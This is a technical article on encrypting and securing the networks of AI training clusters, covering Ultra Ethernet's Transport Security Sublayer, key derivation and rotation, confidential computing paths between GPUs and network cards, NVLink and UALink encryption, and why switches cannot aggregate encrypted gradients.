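Ultra Ethernet has its own encryption layer, the Transport Security Sublayer (TSS), which runs on the network card. It gives a group of endpoints one shared secret, as the draft by Xia and colleagues does, and also borrows from PSP. The design is meant to limit key storage. IPsec needs a stored key for every partner, and PSP removes that requirement only for the receiver. A card that uses TSS stores two 256-bit keys per group, or 64 bytes, whether the group has ten members or 10,000. *Ultra Ethernet for Next-Generation AI and HPC Workloads* (Hoefler, 2025) lists this constant key storage among the layer's main features.

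The drawback is that every member holds a secret that protects all the others. If any member leaks that secret, a switch could read the traffic.

### The trust model and its assumptions

The trust model in section 3.7 of the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.1* (2025) covers attackers on the path between two endpoints, and attackers elsewhere who use features of the network's equipment, such as port mirroring, to watch and insert packets. A malicious switch can both watch and insert packets.

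The consortium's position that switches need not be trusted depends on several assumptions about everything else:

- The card's implementation of the protocol contains no errors.
- The part of the card that holds the keys is sound. The protocol cannot defend against an attacker inside it.
- Privileged software, meaning the kernel driver and part of the card, assigns job numbers and security settings honestly.
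- Some other system attests the endpoints and distributes the keys.

### Joining a secure domain

A secure domain is a group of endpoints that share key material. The usual arrangement is one domain for each training job, although several jobs can share a domain if they don't need protection from each other. A service called the secure domain management entity, here the "domain manager", runs it and may be part of the software that launches jobs. An endpoint joins like this:

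1. The manager finds out how many domains each card can hold and chooses a range of domain numbers that suits all of them.
2. It creates the domain, with a 24-bit number that no other domain on the network uses and a 256-bit group key.
3. It gives the joining endpoint a 32-bit source identifier that is unique within the domain, or uses the endpoint's IP address for this purpose.
4. It sends the endpoint the group key and the current settings. The card stores them in a key database inside its trusted part.
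5. It makes sure that every member has the current settings before members may send.

### Deriving a packet key in cluster mode

TSS has three ways of getting from the group key to the key that encrypts a packet. In direct mode, members encrypt with the group key itself. In cluster mode, each sender has its own key, which any member can compute:

K = KDF(G, "U1", epoch ‖ rekey value ‖ source)

Here G is the group key, ‖ denotes concatenation, and "U1" is a fixed label. The epoch is a 16-bit number that the manager controls, and the rekey value comes from the sender's packet counter. The packet carries the epoch, counter and source unencrypted, so the receiver can compute K without first contacting the sender.

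The key derivation function uses AES-CMAC, which computes a 16-byte output from a key and a message. The card runs it three times, with i = 1, 2 and 3:

Tᵢ = CMAC(G, i ‖ label ‖ 00 ‖ context ‖ length)

The context consists of the epoch, rekey value and source. The 256-bit packet key is T₂ ‖ T₁, and 96 bits of T₃ form a mask for the nonce.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium publishes test values for this calculation. Suppose server A has the IP address 192.168.42.1 and sends one packet of a gradient to server B. The inputs, in hexadecimal, are:

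| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Group key G | 34448a06…43a2b0ca |
| Label "U1" | 5531 |
| Epoch | 1dc0 |
| Packet counter | 74e500000023 |
| Rekey value, from the top 16 bits of the counter | 000074e5 |
| Source, A's IP address | c0a82a01 |
| Output length, 352 bits | 0160 |

The message for the first run is therefore

01 5531 00 1dc0 000074e5 c0a82a01 0160

This is exactly 16 bytes, or one AES block, so each run is fast. With a 128-bit IPv6 address, it is two blocks. The three runs give the packet key 151b4ddb…05fed449 and the mask a7c6992c26b0bd5dd5c20e0c. B's card reads A's address, the epoch and the counter from the packet, looks up G by the domain number, and derives the same two values.

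Because the rekey value here is the top 16 bits of a 48-bit counter, A's key changes automatically after every 2³² packets. An 800-gigabit card sending 4-kilobyte packets at full speed takes about three minutes to send that many. AES-GCM needs key changes because its guarantees weaken as one key encrypts more packets. The consortium's members discussed limits between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets, depending on the assumptions. The same card would reach the lowest of these limits in 5.5 seconds and the highest in 17 minutes.

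Direct mode does not change keys automatically. The manager must send the whole domain a new group key before the members' combined packets reach the limit for the current one. Even so, direct mode is the only mode that every TSS implementation must support. The other two are recommended but not required, so an operator planning a large domain should check that its cards offer cluster mode.

### Client-server mode

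Some services, such as a storage server or an inference system with several customers, have many clients that should not read each other's traffic. In client-server mode, only the server holds the group key G, and each client receives its own finished keys.

When client A sends to the server, the server derives A's key as in cluster mode, from A's source identifier. For traffic to A, the server uses a different label and the identifier of the destination:

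K = KDF(G, "U2", epoch ‖ 0 ‖ destination)

With the consortium's test inputs, this gives a key that begins with 245e67ab instead of 151b4ddb. A client therefore needs a separate key for each direction, although the consortium's summary table uses one name for both. A client cannot derive G from its own keys, so it cannot compute another client's keys. Automatic rekeying also needs G, so a client cannot follow it, and TSS leaves that feature out of this mode.

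### Building the nonce

Each AES-GCM nonce combines the sender's identity with the epoch and a counter that rises with every packet:

nonce = (source ‖ epoch ‖ counter) ⊕ mask

For A's packet this is

c0a82a01 1dc0 74e500000023 ⊕ a7c6992c26b0bd5dd5c20e0c = 676eb32d3b70c9b8d5c20e2f

The mask hides the nonce from anyone who reads the header. Nonces stay unique because two different inputs XORed with the same mask still differ. The 48-bit counter lasts about 133 days at full speed. It is officially called the "time-stamp counter", but it counts packets instead of reading a clock, so TSS avoids PSP's problem with clock adjustments.

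Including the source in the nonce matters most in direct mode, where two members could otherwise encrypt with the same key and the same count. With IPv6 and no separate source identifier, the nonce is too short to hold the 128-bit address and contains the domain number instead. The consortium forbids direct mode in that configuration.

A reboot is the remaining danger, because a card that loses its counter would start again from zero. The card must either preserve its counter across the reboot or get a new epoch from the manager before it sends anything. While a group key is in use, the manager can raise the epoch but not lower it.

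The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Release Notes* (2026) for version 1.0.3 list one change to section 3.7, a clarification of how endpoints create the nonce mask in direct mode. The version also adds a timing setting, in the delivery layer above TSS, for connections that close and reopen after a lost packet.

### Rotating the group key

Each card has two key slots per domain, and one bit in every packet, the association number, identifies the slot in use. The two slots let the members change keys without stopping traffic:

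1. The manager tells all members to move to the other slot and supplies a new group key, or instructions for deriving one.
2. Each member installs the new key and accepts packets under either key.
3. Members start sending with the new key. The epoch and packet counters return to zero.
4. After a transition period, members stop accepting the old key.

Rotation shuts out an endpoint that once held the group key, unlike the smaller changes that TSS makes to derived keys.

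| Change | Who starts it | What it changes | Shuts out a former member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rekey value | The sender's packet counter | That sender's derived key | No |
| New epoch | The manager | The nonce, and any derived keys | No |
| Key rotation | The manager | The group key | Yes, if nobody can derive the new key from the old one |

### Rejecting replayed and stale packets

The delivery layer, rather than TSS, detects replays. After TSS decrypts and authenticates a packet, the delivery layer checks the sequence number inside it. For ordered delivery, the receiver rejects packets with old sequence numbers. For reliable unordered delivery, which suits senders that spread packets over many routes, the receiver applies each packet only once.

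To keep sequence numbers from repeating within a connection, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium requires the connection to close before it has sent 2³¹ packets (about 88 seconds at full speed). A switch could still store the packets that opened an old connection and deliver them later. The endpoints never reuse a starting sequence number under the same key, so the receiver rejects the replayed packets.

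Two delivery services lack replay protection. The first is for operations that are supposed to have the same effect however often they run, and the receiver keeps no record of what it has accepted. Assuming that repeats are harmless is risky for training data if servers reuse their buffers. The consortium suggests using an application-level nonce, rekeying frequently, or turning the service off. Only the profile for high-performance computing requires this service. The second service, which all profiles include, sends unreliable datagrams and leaves replay checks to the application.

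Receivers can also reject packets from old epochs. If the current epoch is E, the packet's epoch is e, and the operator allows L older epochs, the card drops the packet when

E − e > L

With E = 7 and L = 1, the receiver accepts packets from epochs 6 and 7 and drops those from epoch 5. This check is optional, and its precision depends on how often the manager schedules epoch changes. If the epoch changes once a day, a recorded datagram can stay valid for a day or more.

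Cards also count packets that fail authentication, to limit how many times an attacker can guess the check value. Once the count passes a threshold, the card must drop all packets in that domain and alert the manager. A switch can read the domain number, so it could send invalid packets until the card stops accepting the job's traffic. This is one of several ways a switch can disrupt training without a key.

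### The packet, field by field

TSS adds a header of 12 or 16 bytes and a check value of 16 bytes. The consortium defines a version that runs directly over IP and one that runs over UDP. In the UDP version, a packet looks like this, with the encrypted parts in bold:

Ethernet | IP | UDP | TSS header | **delivery header | operation header | gradient** | check value

The delivery header contains the connection and sequence numbers. The operation header contains the job number, the memory location and the key that authorises access to it.

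The operator sets two offsets, one where authentication starts and one where encryption starts. The authenticated bytes must be contiguous. This works because in both versions of IP, the fields that switches need to change come before the addresses. If authentication starts at the source address, it covers everything that must stay the same and leaves out the fields that switches change.

| Field | Protection | What a switch may rewrite |
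|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | None | The addresses, on each cable |
| IP congestion mark (ECN) | None | Sets it when a queue is long |
| IP service class (DSCP) | None | Changes it when trimming a packet |
| IP hop limit and IPv4 header checksum | None | Updates them at every hop |
| IP length | None | Changes it when trimming a packet |
| IP addresses | Authenticated | Nothing |
| UDP ports | Authenticated | Nothing |
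| UDP checksum | None; senders count it as zero when they compute the check value | Nothing in normal operation |
| TSS header: domain number, source, epoch, counter | Authenticated | Nothing |
| Delivery and operation headers, gradient | Encrypted and authenticated | Nothing |

The table assumes the most protective settings, which the consortium recommends but does not require. An operator can leave the delivery and operation headers readable. If the card uses the IP source address to build the key or nonce, that address must be in the authenticated part of the packet. If the packet carries a separate source identifier, authentication could begin later in the packet and leave both the source and destination IP addresses unprotected.

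Switches can read the UDP source port, so packet spraying works under TSS without the difficulties that IPsec has. But if a switch changes the port, the receiver rejects the packet.

A card must also accept Ultra Ethernet packets with no TSS header, since protected and unprotected services can run side by side. It passes these packets up with a flag that marks them as unauthenticated. A switch could therefore insert a plaintext write that the receiver might act on. The layer that handles memory operations has to prevent this by checking that each packet arrived through the secure domain to which its service belongs. Cards count the packets that bypass TSS in each direction, and both counters should stay at zero on a port that should carry only encrypted traffic.

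### Why congestion marks and trimming stay outside

Switches signal congestion by setting the ECN bits in packets that pass through them, and senders slow down in response. If the check value covered those bits, a switch would need the key to recompute it after changing them, which would put the switch back in the trusted computing base. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium gives the same reason for putting the service class out of scope: protecting it "requires trusting/authenticating the switch function". Endpoints have to treat all congestion information as untrusted.

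Packet trimming goes further, because the switch removes most of the packet:

1. A packet arrives at a switch that has no buffer space for it.
2. The switch cuts off the end of the packet. With TSS over UDP, it keeps at least 40 bytes after the IP header, enough to include the delivery header.
3. It changes the service class to one that means "trimmed", corrects the IP length, and forwards the stump, normally through a faster queue.
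4. The receiver finds the sequence number in the stump and asks the sender to transmit the packet again.

The receiver learns of the loss within one round trip instead of waiting for a timeout. But cutting the packet also removes its check value, so the receiver can decrypt the rest but not authenticate it. With AES-GCM, anyone can then alter specific bits of the decrypted text. If a switch changes the ciphertext from C to C ⊕ D, it decrypts to P ⊕ D, where P is the original plaintext. A switch could turn one sequence number into another, or make repeated changes and watch how the endpoint reacts.

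The consortium requires that a trimmed packet give an attacker no more influence than marking or dropping packets would. It must not open a connection, place data in memory, cause the receiver to reject later data, or cause more retransmission than an ordinary loss would. It also does not count as an authentication failure, because otherwise normal congestion could shut down the domain. A card may discard encrypted trimmed packets, which reduces speed somewhat but does not weaken security. Trimming is optional for switches.

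These rules keep a malicious switch from using trimming to change gradients. This protection depends on each vendor implementing the rules correctly, because no cryptographic check enforces them.

### What one compromised member can do

In cluster mode, each packet carries every input to the sender's key except G. An endpoint that has G can therefore compute any other member's key and decrypt all traffic in the domain, including traffic between two other members. It can also forge packets from any member, using job numbers and memory keys read from the decrypted traffic. Giving each sender a separate key limits how much one key encrypts, but it doesn't isolate members from each other. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium acknowledges that processes within a domain have no security isolation from one another.

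A malicious program on a server is not enough to read the whole job's traffic, because the group key is supposed to stay inside the trusted part of the card. An attacker has to extract the key or take control of that part, and also needs copies of the packets, which a malicious switch can supply. One compromised card and one compromised switch could together expose everything that passes through that switch.

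With a different IPsec key for every pair, the damage would be much smaller. In a cluster of 10,000 cards, each card belongs to 9,999 of the 49,995,000 pairs, so one leaked card exposes the traffic of 0.02% of pairs. With a single secure domain, it exposes all of them. The risk also grows with the size of the domain. If each of n cards has an independent chance p of leaking its keys during a training run, the chance that the group key leaks is

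1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1 in 10,000 and n = 10,000, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. Real leaks would probably not be independent, since one firmware flaw could affect every card of the same model, but such a flaw would also undermine IPsec.

Smaller domains would reduce the exposure. Many collectives run within fixed groups of accelerators, and an operator could give each group its own domain if the cards can hold enough domains. Client-server mode limits a compromised client to its own traffic with the server, but it doesn't suit collectives whose members all exchange data as peers.

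To remove a member, the manager can rotate the group key or move everyone else to a new domain. In a domain of 10,000 endpoints, either method requires getting a new key to the other 9,999. The removed member still has the old key, so the manager cannot use the form of rotation in which members compute the next key from the current one, or send the new key encrypted under the old one.

During a normal rotation, members keep accepting the old key for a while, so an expelled member could continue forging packets during that time. An operator responding to a compromise would want to make this period very short, even if that causes some retransmissions. Rotation also doesn't protect past traffic, because anyone with the old group key can still decrypt packets that a switch recorded before the change.

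### Which devices have to include it

Ultra Ethernet defines three profiles, which are sets of features that an endpoint must support. AI Base is the simplest, AI Full adds features for training and inference, and HPC is the most extensive. Encryption is optional in all three, so a card without TSS can comply with any profile. The operator of a cluster that uses such cards cannot turn TSS on.

For buyers, security in Ultra Ethernet is an optional add-on. *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes Rambus products, says it is "not an optional add-on", which may describe how the designers approached it.

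The article announces two Rambus designs for TSS, both for speeds up to 1.6 terabits per second. One is an encryption engine for chip makers that already have their own key database, and the other adds the database, key management and statistics. Rambus expects chip makers to build the designs into programmable network cards. They are evidence that TSS can run in hardware at current network speeds, but Semiconductor Engineering names no finished card that contains them. Operators can't tell from a claim of Ultra Ethernet compliance whether a card has TSS, so in 2026 they have to confirm it with the vendor for each model.

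## What must be trusted in place of the switch

When two network cards encrypt the traffic between them with IPsec, PSP or Ultra Ethernet's security layer, the switches along the path handle only ciphertext. The second premise of the argument for unverified switches is that only trustworthy endpoints hold the keys. But a gradient starts in an accelerator's memory and passes through several other components before the network card encrypts it.

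### Between the accelerator and the network card

When server A sends a gradient to server B, A's card normally reads it straight out of the accelerator's memory. NVIDIA's name for this is GPUDirect RDMA. The gradient crosses PCIe, the bus that connects the processors, accelerators and cards inside a server, and it stays plaintext until it reaches the card's encryption stage. An operator who encrypts on the card therefore has to trust:

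- the card and its firmware, which handle both the plaintext and the keys
- the PCIe wiring, and any PCIe switch between the accelerator and the card
- the operating system or hypervisor, which decides what memory the card may read
- the baseboard management controller, a small extra processor through which technicians administer the server remotely

These are realistic points of attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, note that PCIe analysers, which sit between two devices and record all traffic between them, are common in the industry because engineers use them for debugging. They also warn that a technician who logs in to the management controller gets full access to the node, including firmware updates.

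The network card was already in the trusted computing base before the operator turned encryption on, because it handled plaintext. With encryption, it also holds keys. A compromised card exposes its own server's traffic even without keys, but if it holds a group key, as in an Ultra Ethernet secure domain, it can expose the traffic of every member.

A full three-tier network of 64-port switches needs about 5N ÷ 64 switches for N network cards, or roughly 780 for 10,000 cards. Encryption removes those switches from the trusted computing base, but the 10,000 cards remain in it. If the cards all run the same firmware, the operator can review it once for all of them, but a flaw in it can affect every card. A plain network card runs much less software than a switch with a full operating system. A DPU may run a full operating system too, in which case the operator still depends on software about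 as complex as the switch's.

### Three places to encrypt

The operator can keep plaintext away from the card by encrypting earlier, in a confidential virtual machine (one that runs in a trusted execution environment). According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), such a machine usually works with an untrusted network card by encrypting data in its private memory, for example with TLS, and copying the ciphertext to a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The card collects the ciphertext from there.

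This arrangement removes the card from the trusted computing base for content, but it relies on the CPU's security features and all the software in the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues list published flaws in both main CPU technologies, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which require prompt firmware and microcode updates. A server that has missed an update may not be as trustworthy as the second premise requires.

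The virtual machine encrypts only the content of each transfer. The card writes the RDMA headers, so a switch can read the remote key and forge a write unless the card also encrypts the packet. The forged data can only land in the staging buffer, because the card cannot access private memory. If the virtual machine checks integrity and freshness, it rejects the forged data, so the switch can disrupt the transfer but cannot insert a false gradient.

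The third place is the accelerator itself. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware for this, which Nertney and Mandakolathur describe as covering every path in and out of the chip with 256-bit AES-GCM. For PCIe traffic, however, the GPU negotiates its keys with the driver in its own server's confidential virtual machine. B's accelerator doesn't have those keys, so the virtual machine has to decrypt the gradient and encrypt it again before sending it to B.

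Accelerators that shared keys with each other would avoid this step, but they would still depend on some software, because the program that controls an accelerator can make it copy the weights out. Gu and colleagues count the confidential virtual machine as a critical part of the trusted computing base partly because it has full authority to configure the GPU.

| Where encryption happens | Trusted in each server | No longer trusted with content |
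|---|---|---|
| Network card | Accelerator, operating system or hypervisor, management controller, PCIe path, card | Network switches |
| Confidential virtual machine, with the accelerator in confidential mode | Accelerator, CPU and its security firmware, software in the virtual machine | Network switches, card, PCIe path, hypervisor, management controller |
| Accelerator, with keys shared between accelerators | Accelerator, the software that controls it, and the CPU that protects that software | The same as in the row above |

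All three also require trusting whoever supplies the keys. Which row an operator needs depends on what it distrusts. A company that owns its servers and distrusts only its switches can encrypt on the card and leave confidential computing off, but one that rents servers and distrusts the provider needs one of the other two options.

The accelerator appears in every row of the table, and outsiders can check little of it. Most of NVIDIA's confidential-computing firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues studied an H100 GPU by intercepting what its drivers exchanged with it. They found that some details of the command queue between CPU and GPU were unencrypted in shared memory. An attacker who controlled the host could use these details to reorder, repeat or drop commands, although the contents of the commands stayed protected. The researchers also timed 4,394 transfers and could tell 4,096-byte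 transfers from much smaller ones by how long they took. They reported both findings to NVIDIA. Neither finding exposes weights directly, and a network switch has no access to the queue, but they show that protection inside a server is less complete than the table suggests.

### The detour through the CPUs

Confidential computing currently conflicts with GPUDirect RDMA, the fast path between the accelerator and the network card. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that turning on confidential computing for the GPU blocks GPUDirect RDMA outright. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and they tested a machine with eight B200 GPUs and Intel CPUs with TDX.

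Data for another server has to go from GPU to CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the GPU there. If the virtual machines encrypt the network traffic in the usual way, a gradient takes this route:

1. A's GPU encrypts the gradient for A's virtual machine and writes it to a "bounce buffer", a staging area in memory that devices can reach.
2. A's virtual machine decrypts the gradient into private memory, encrypts it for B's virtual machine, and puts the result in an open buffer.
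3. A's card sends the ciphertext through the switches, and B's card places it in an open buffer on B.
4. B's virtual machine decrypts the gradient and encrypts it for B's GPU.
5. B's GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it.

The gradient is encrypted and decrypted three times, compared with once when the cards handle encryption. The path between one GPU and its CPU is also slow. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second, a tenth of what an 800-gigabit card can send. They did not time transfers between servers, so their results don't show how much this route would slow a training run that spans many machines.

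Handing the second encryption to the card would let the hypervisor read the gradient, because A's virtual machine would have to leave it as plaintext in the open buffer for the card to collect. Card encryption can still be useful on top of the virtual machine's own, because it hides the RDMA headers from the switches.

### How TDISP would restore the direct path

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for admitting a PCIe device, such as a GPU or a network card, into a confidential virtual machine's protected environment. Intel's implementation is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Gu and colleagues describe the main steps:

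1. The host asks the device for signed evidence of its identity and firmware.
2. Trusted software on the CPU checks the evidence against its security policy and passes it to the virtual machine.
3. The virtual machine decides whether to admit the device.
4. The CPU and the device encrypt the PCIe traffic between them with a companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE).
5. The device can now read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. The CPU's memory-access controls keep it away from other virtual machines.

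Asad and Grunseid expect that GPUDirect RDMA would work again inside the protected environment if the GPU and the network card both supported TDISP. The gradient would go from the GPU to the card over encrypted PCIe, and the card would encrypt it for the network. The devices would do all the encryption in hardware, and the bounce buffers would no longer be needed.

A PCIe switch inside the server that decrypted and re-encrypted traffic would be in the trusted computing base, as a network switch is under MACsec. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that any PCIe switch between CPU and GPU should support IDE "flow through", in which it forwards the encrypted traffic without decrypting it.

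TDISP also brings the network card back into the trusted computing base. On the slow route, the card carried only data that the virtual machine had already encrypted, but on the direct route it handles plaintext and can access private memory. Gu and colleagues note that Intel's design explicitly requires trust in the device. The direct route is faster, but the operator has to assess the card's firmware.

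TDISP support was still incomplete in mid-2026. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in August 2025 that Blackwell GPUs could use TDISP with a compatible CPU and suitable firmware and drivers, but they described it as a future alternative to bounce buffers. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's release notes for driver 590 listed only transfers through bounce buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, included PCIe link encryption and device authentication, the first pieces of the necessary support, and more was due in later versions. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), a Tinfoil benchmark report from June, still listed the Linux kernel among the places where TDISP support was missing.

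Asad and Grunseid wrote in the same month that the hardware and driver support required for a GPU and a network card together was not yet shipping on the system they tested. Their finding covers one combination of NVIDIA GPUs and Intel CPUs. An operator considering another platform should ask for a demonstration with both devices in one virtual machine, because TDISP on the GPU alone does not restore the direct path.

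### Releasing keys only to attested endpoints

An operator can enforce the second premise with a key service that gives keys only to endpoints that pass attestation. To receive a traffic key, an endpoint could create a temporary key pair and include the public key in its signed attestation report. If the report passes, the service encrypts the traffic key with that public key and sends it to the endpoint, which decrypts it inside its protected part.

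The signed report must include the public key. Otherwise a malicious host could forward a genuine report from an uncompromised machine and obtain the traffic key.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a similar procedure for the keys that decrypt a model. The company's Remote Attestation Service checks the GPU's report together with measurements from the CPU. The confidential virtual machine can receive secrets only after this check. The description does not mention evidence from network cards or switches.

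That omission does no harm when the virtual machine encrypts the network traffic, since the card never has the keys. If the card encrypts the traffic, the service would be releasing a key without checking the device that will store it, so the operator needs a separate report from the card. NVIDIA's device attestation guide covers network cards, so the service can require such a report, at least for NVIDIA's own cards.

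An attacker can also take over a running endpoint after it passes attestation, then use its keys until the operator replaces them. NVIDIA treats attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, while the design for rented machines with encrypted disks repeats it about every 72 minutes. Frequent attestation shortens the attacker's access only if a failed check also triggers a key change that excludes the endpoint.

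Customers who rely on NVIDIA's service trust the same company to make the GPU, sign its firmware, publish the reference measurements and run the check. NVIDIA's release notes also list a local verifier, which lets an operator run the check without NVIDIA's online service. The GPU's certificate and the reference measurements still come from NVIDIA.

### If the key service or its administrator is compromised

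Key services follow two broad designs, which fail differently. In the first, the service creates the traffic keys and distributes them, as the domain manager does in Ultra Ethernet. In the second, the service only certifies that an endpoint has passed attestation, and the endpoints then agree on keys, as in IKEv2.

| What goes wrong | Service distributes a group key | Service certifies endpoints, which agree their own keys |
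|---|---|---|
| An attacker copies the service's secrets and controls a switch | Reads and forges all traffic under the stolen keys, and decrypts earlier recordings made under them | Can certify an impostor and insert it into new connections, but cannot decrypt earlier recordings |
| An administrator approves malicious firmware | The bad endpoint receives the group key and can decrypt everyone's traffic | The bad endpoint can read its own connections |
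| The service goes offline | Running traffic continues, but new endpoints cannot join and the group key cannot change | Running traffic continues, but endpoints without a valid certificate cannot open connections |

Earlier recordings stay safe in the second design because each pair computes its key from temporary secrets, which both sides then delete, and the service never has the key.

A dishonest administrator is harder to guard against than a thief. The administrator can admit a malicious endpoint simply by adding its measurements to the approved list. Every signature is then valid, and the service releases the key as its policy requires. The operator can require two people to approve each change to the list and record changes in a log that the administrator cannot edit. It can also run the service in a trusted execution environment and have endpoints verify its attestation before they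 join. These measures make abuse harder or more visible, but someone must still be trusted to decide which firmware is acceptable.

The key service also concentrates risk, because compromising a service that distributes group keys can expose the whole cluster's traffic to anyone who can copy packets, whereas a compromised switch in an unencrypted network exposes only the traffic that passes through it. This is probably still a good trade for most operators, because they can guard one small service more closely than hundreds of switches. It is a poor trade if the same administrators run both the key service and the switches, since an attacker could then use one stolen administrator account to get both the keys and the packets.

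### NVLink switches in Hopper and Blackwell

Traffic that stays on the scale-up network passes through separate switches, not through the network cards. Whether those switches must be trusted depends on where the accelerators' encryption begins and ends.

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, so the four NVLink switches, each connected to all eight GPUs, are in the trusted computing base for both confidentiality and integrity. NVIDIA says it didn't encrypt the traffic for performance reasons. The mode does assign all eight GPUs to one virtual machine, so no other customer's virtual machine has a GPU in the group.

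Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, but software support arrived after the hardware. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one reply promised the feature for B200 systems in a coming release, and a user later confirmed that it worked with driver 590. An operator with an older driver should check that the feature is available before relying on it.

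"NVLink encryption" could mean that the switch decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, as with MACsec, or that it only forwards ciphertext between GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur write only that the NVLink pathway is encrypted, which fits both designs.

Several pieces of indirect evidence favour encryption from GPU to GPU:

- Gu and colleagues reason that confidential computing across several GPUs needs a separate key for each pair, or 28 pairs for eight GPUs. They derived this from the threat model, without a Blackwell system to test.
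- Asad and Grunseid report that confidential computing blocks multicast in the NVLink switches, which would make sense if the switches could not read the data, although NVIDIA may have had another reason.
- The attestation evidence that NVIDIA describes for Blackwell comes from the GPU and CPU. If the switches handled plaintext, one would expect NVIDIA to check them too, as it does on Hopper.
- Targon, in a set-up guide for Blackwell servers, has the administrator load a module on the host for controlling the NVLink switches. Confidential computing assumes that the host may be hostile, so giving plaintext to switches under its control would defeat the purpose.

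None of this proves that the switches lack keys. It is also unclear whether anyone still attests them. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* announces a library that collects evidence from both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but the only NVLink switch it names is the LS10, the model in Hopper servers. This suggests that switch attestation has become less important on Blackwell, but does not show that NVIDIA has dropped it. Operators need to find out from NVIDIA which chips hold the NVLink keys before they can count Blackwell's NVLink switches as outside the trusted computing base.

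The answer will matter more as these systems grow. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises rack-wide confidential computing for the 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72. If each pair of GPUs had its own key, the rack would need 2,556 keys.

### UALink and optional authentication

UALink is an open standard for scale-up networks and an alternative to NVLink. Its designers first left security to higher layers, but added a security framework, UALinkSec, before version 1.0 appeared in April 2025. *Securing UALink* (Neustadter and van der Leest, 2026) describes encryption in UALinkSec as mandatory and authentication as optional.

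They work for Synopsys, which has a seat on the UALink consortium's board and sells a UALinkSec design to chip makers. The company is well placed to know the standard, and its product matches the description, with AES-GCM encryption and optional support for authentication. But the article is a product announcement, and it's unclear from it whether "mandatory" means that every UALink device must include encryption or only that a link using UALinkSec must encrypt.

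Encryption without authentication leaves the switch trusted for integrity. As with Ultra Ethernet's trimmed packets, the receiver has no check value to verify, so a switch that XORs a pattern D into the ciphertext flips the same bits of the decrypted data. Suppose a gradient value is 0.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training that has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The switch can change it without knowing what it is:

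| Pattern D that the switch applies | Bits after decryption | Value that the receiver uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| 1 00000000 0000000 | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| 0 10000000 0000000 | 0 11111110 0000000 | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the first bit of every value reverses that accelerator's contribution to the all-reduce. Flipping the second bit can make the values large enough to dominate the sum. The switch needs only the position where the numbers begin in the message, which is easy to work out when software uses a regular layout. An ordinary checksum inside the encrypted data may not stop this either. With a CRC, the most common kind on network links, the switch can calculate which checksum bits its change affects and flip those too.

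Nertney and Mandakolathur also warn that encryption alone does not prevent tampering, but they think an attacker is highly unlikely to produce a predictable result and expect silent errors instead. This understates the danger of using AES-GCM without its check value, because an attacker can then choose exactly which bits change.

The keys also need protection inside each accelerator. In the Synopsys design, a circuit derives a root key from tiny physical differences between chips, so the chip doesn't need to store it. A separate security module programs keys derived from the root key into the UALinkSec hardware. Both the circuit and the module are part of the trusted computing base, as is whatever system lets accelerators obtain matching keys. The design supports up to 1,024 accelerators, or 523,776 pairs, and its hardware can derive keys on demand.

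Neustadter and van der Leest describe UALinkSec as protecting "point-to-point accelerator links", which leaves unclear whether traffic stays encrypted inside a switch. Before excluding a UALink switch from the trusted computing base, an operator has to turn on authentication and confirm that only the accelerators hold the keys.

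## Switches that add up or copy the data they carry

In some clusters, the switches take part in the collectives. They add up gradients and forward only the total, or they copy one packet to many accelerators. The third premise of the argument for unverified switches, that no switch needs to read or change the content, is false in these clusters. A switch can't add values it can't interpret, and even copying becomes harder once the endpoints encrypt their packets.

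### How a switch adds up gradients

Adding values inside the switch is called in-network reduction. The best-known commercial version is SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol), which NVIDIA builds into its InfiniBand switches. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) describes how these switches intercept the packets of an all-reduce, add the values in their own arithmetic units at line speed, and send the result back to the servers.

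In a network with several tiers, the switches form a tree. Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues (2026), in *In-Network Collective Operations*, set out the procedure, in which the "workers" are the machines taking part in the all-reduce:

1. Each worker sends its gradient up the tree once.
2. A switch waits for the gradients from all its children, adds them, and sends one sum to the switch above.
3. The root switch adds the last sums and so has the total.
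4. The total travels back down, and each switch copies it to all its children.

SwitchML, the system in *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation*, adds up workers' gradients on a single programmable Ethernet switch. The switch has far too little memory to hold a whole gradient, so the workers send it in small pieces. Each piece goes to a numbered slot, where the switch keeps a running sum and a record of which workers have contributed, so that it doesn't count a retransmitted packet twice. When the last worker's piece arrives, the switch sends the sum to all the workers and reuses the slot. The switch therefore has to read the slot number, the sender and every value.

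### Why a switch can't add AES-GCM packets

AES-GCM combines plaintext with a keystream by exclusive-or, so adding two ciphertexts doesn't produce an encryption of the plaintexts' sum. Suppose two workers hold the 4-bit values 3 and 5, and their keystreams are 9 and 12. They send 3 ⊕ 9 = 10 and 5 ⊕ 12 = 9. The switch adds these to get 19, which becomes 3 when it drops the carry, while the true sum is 8.

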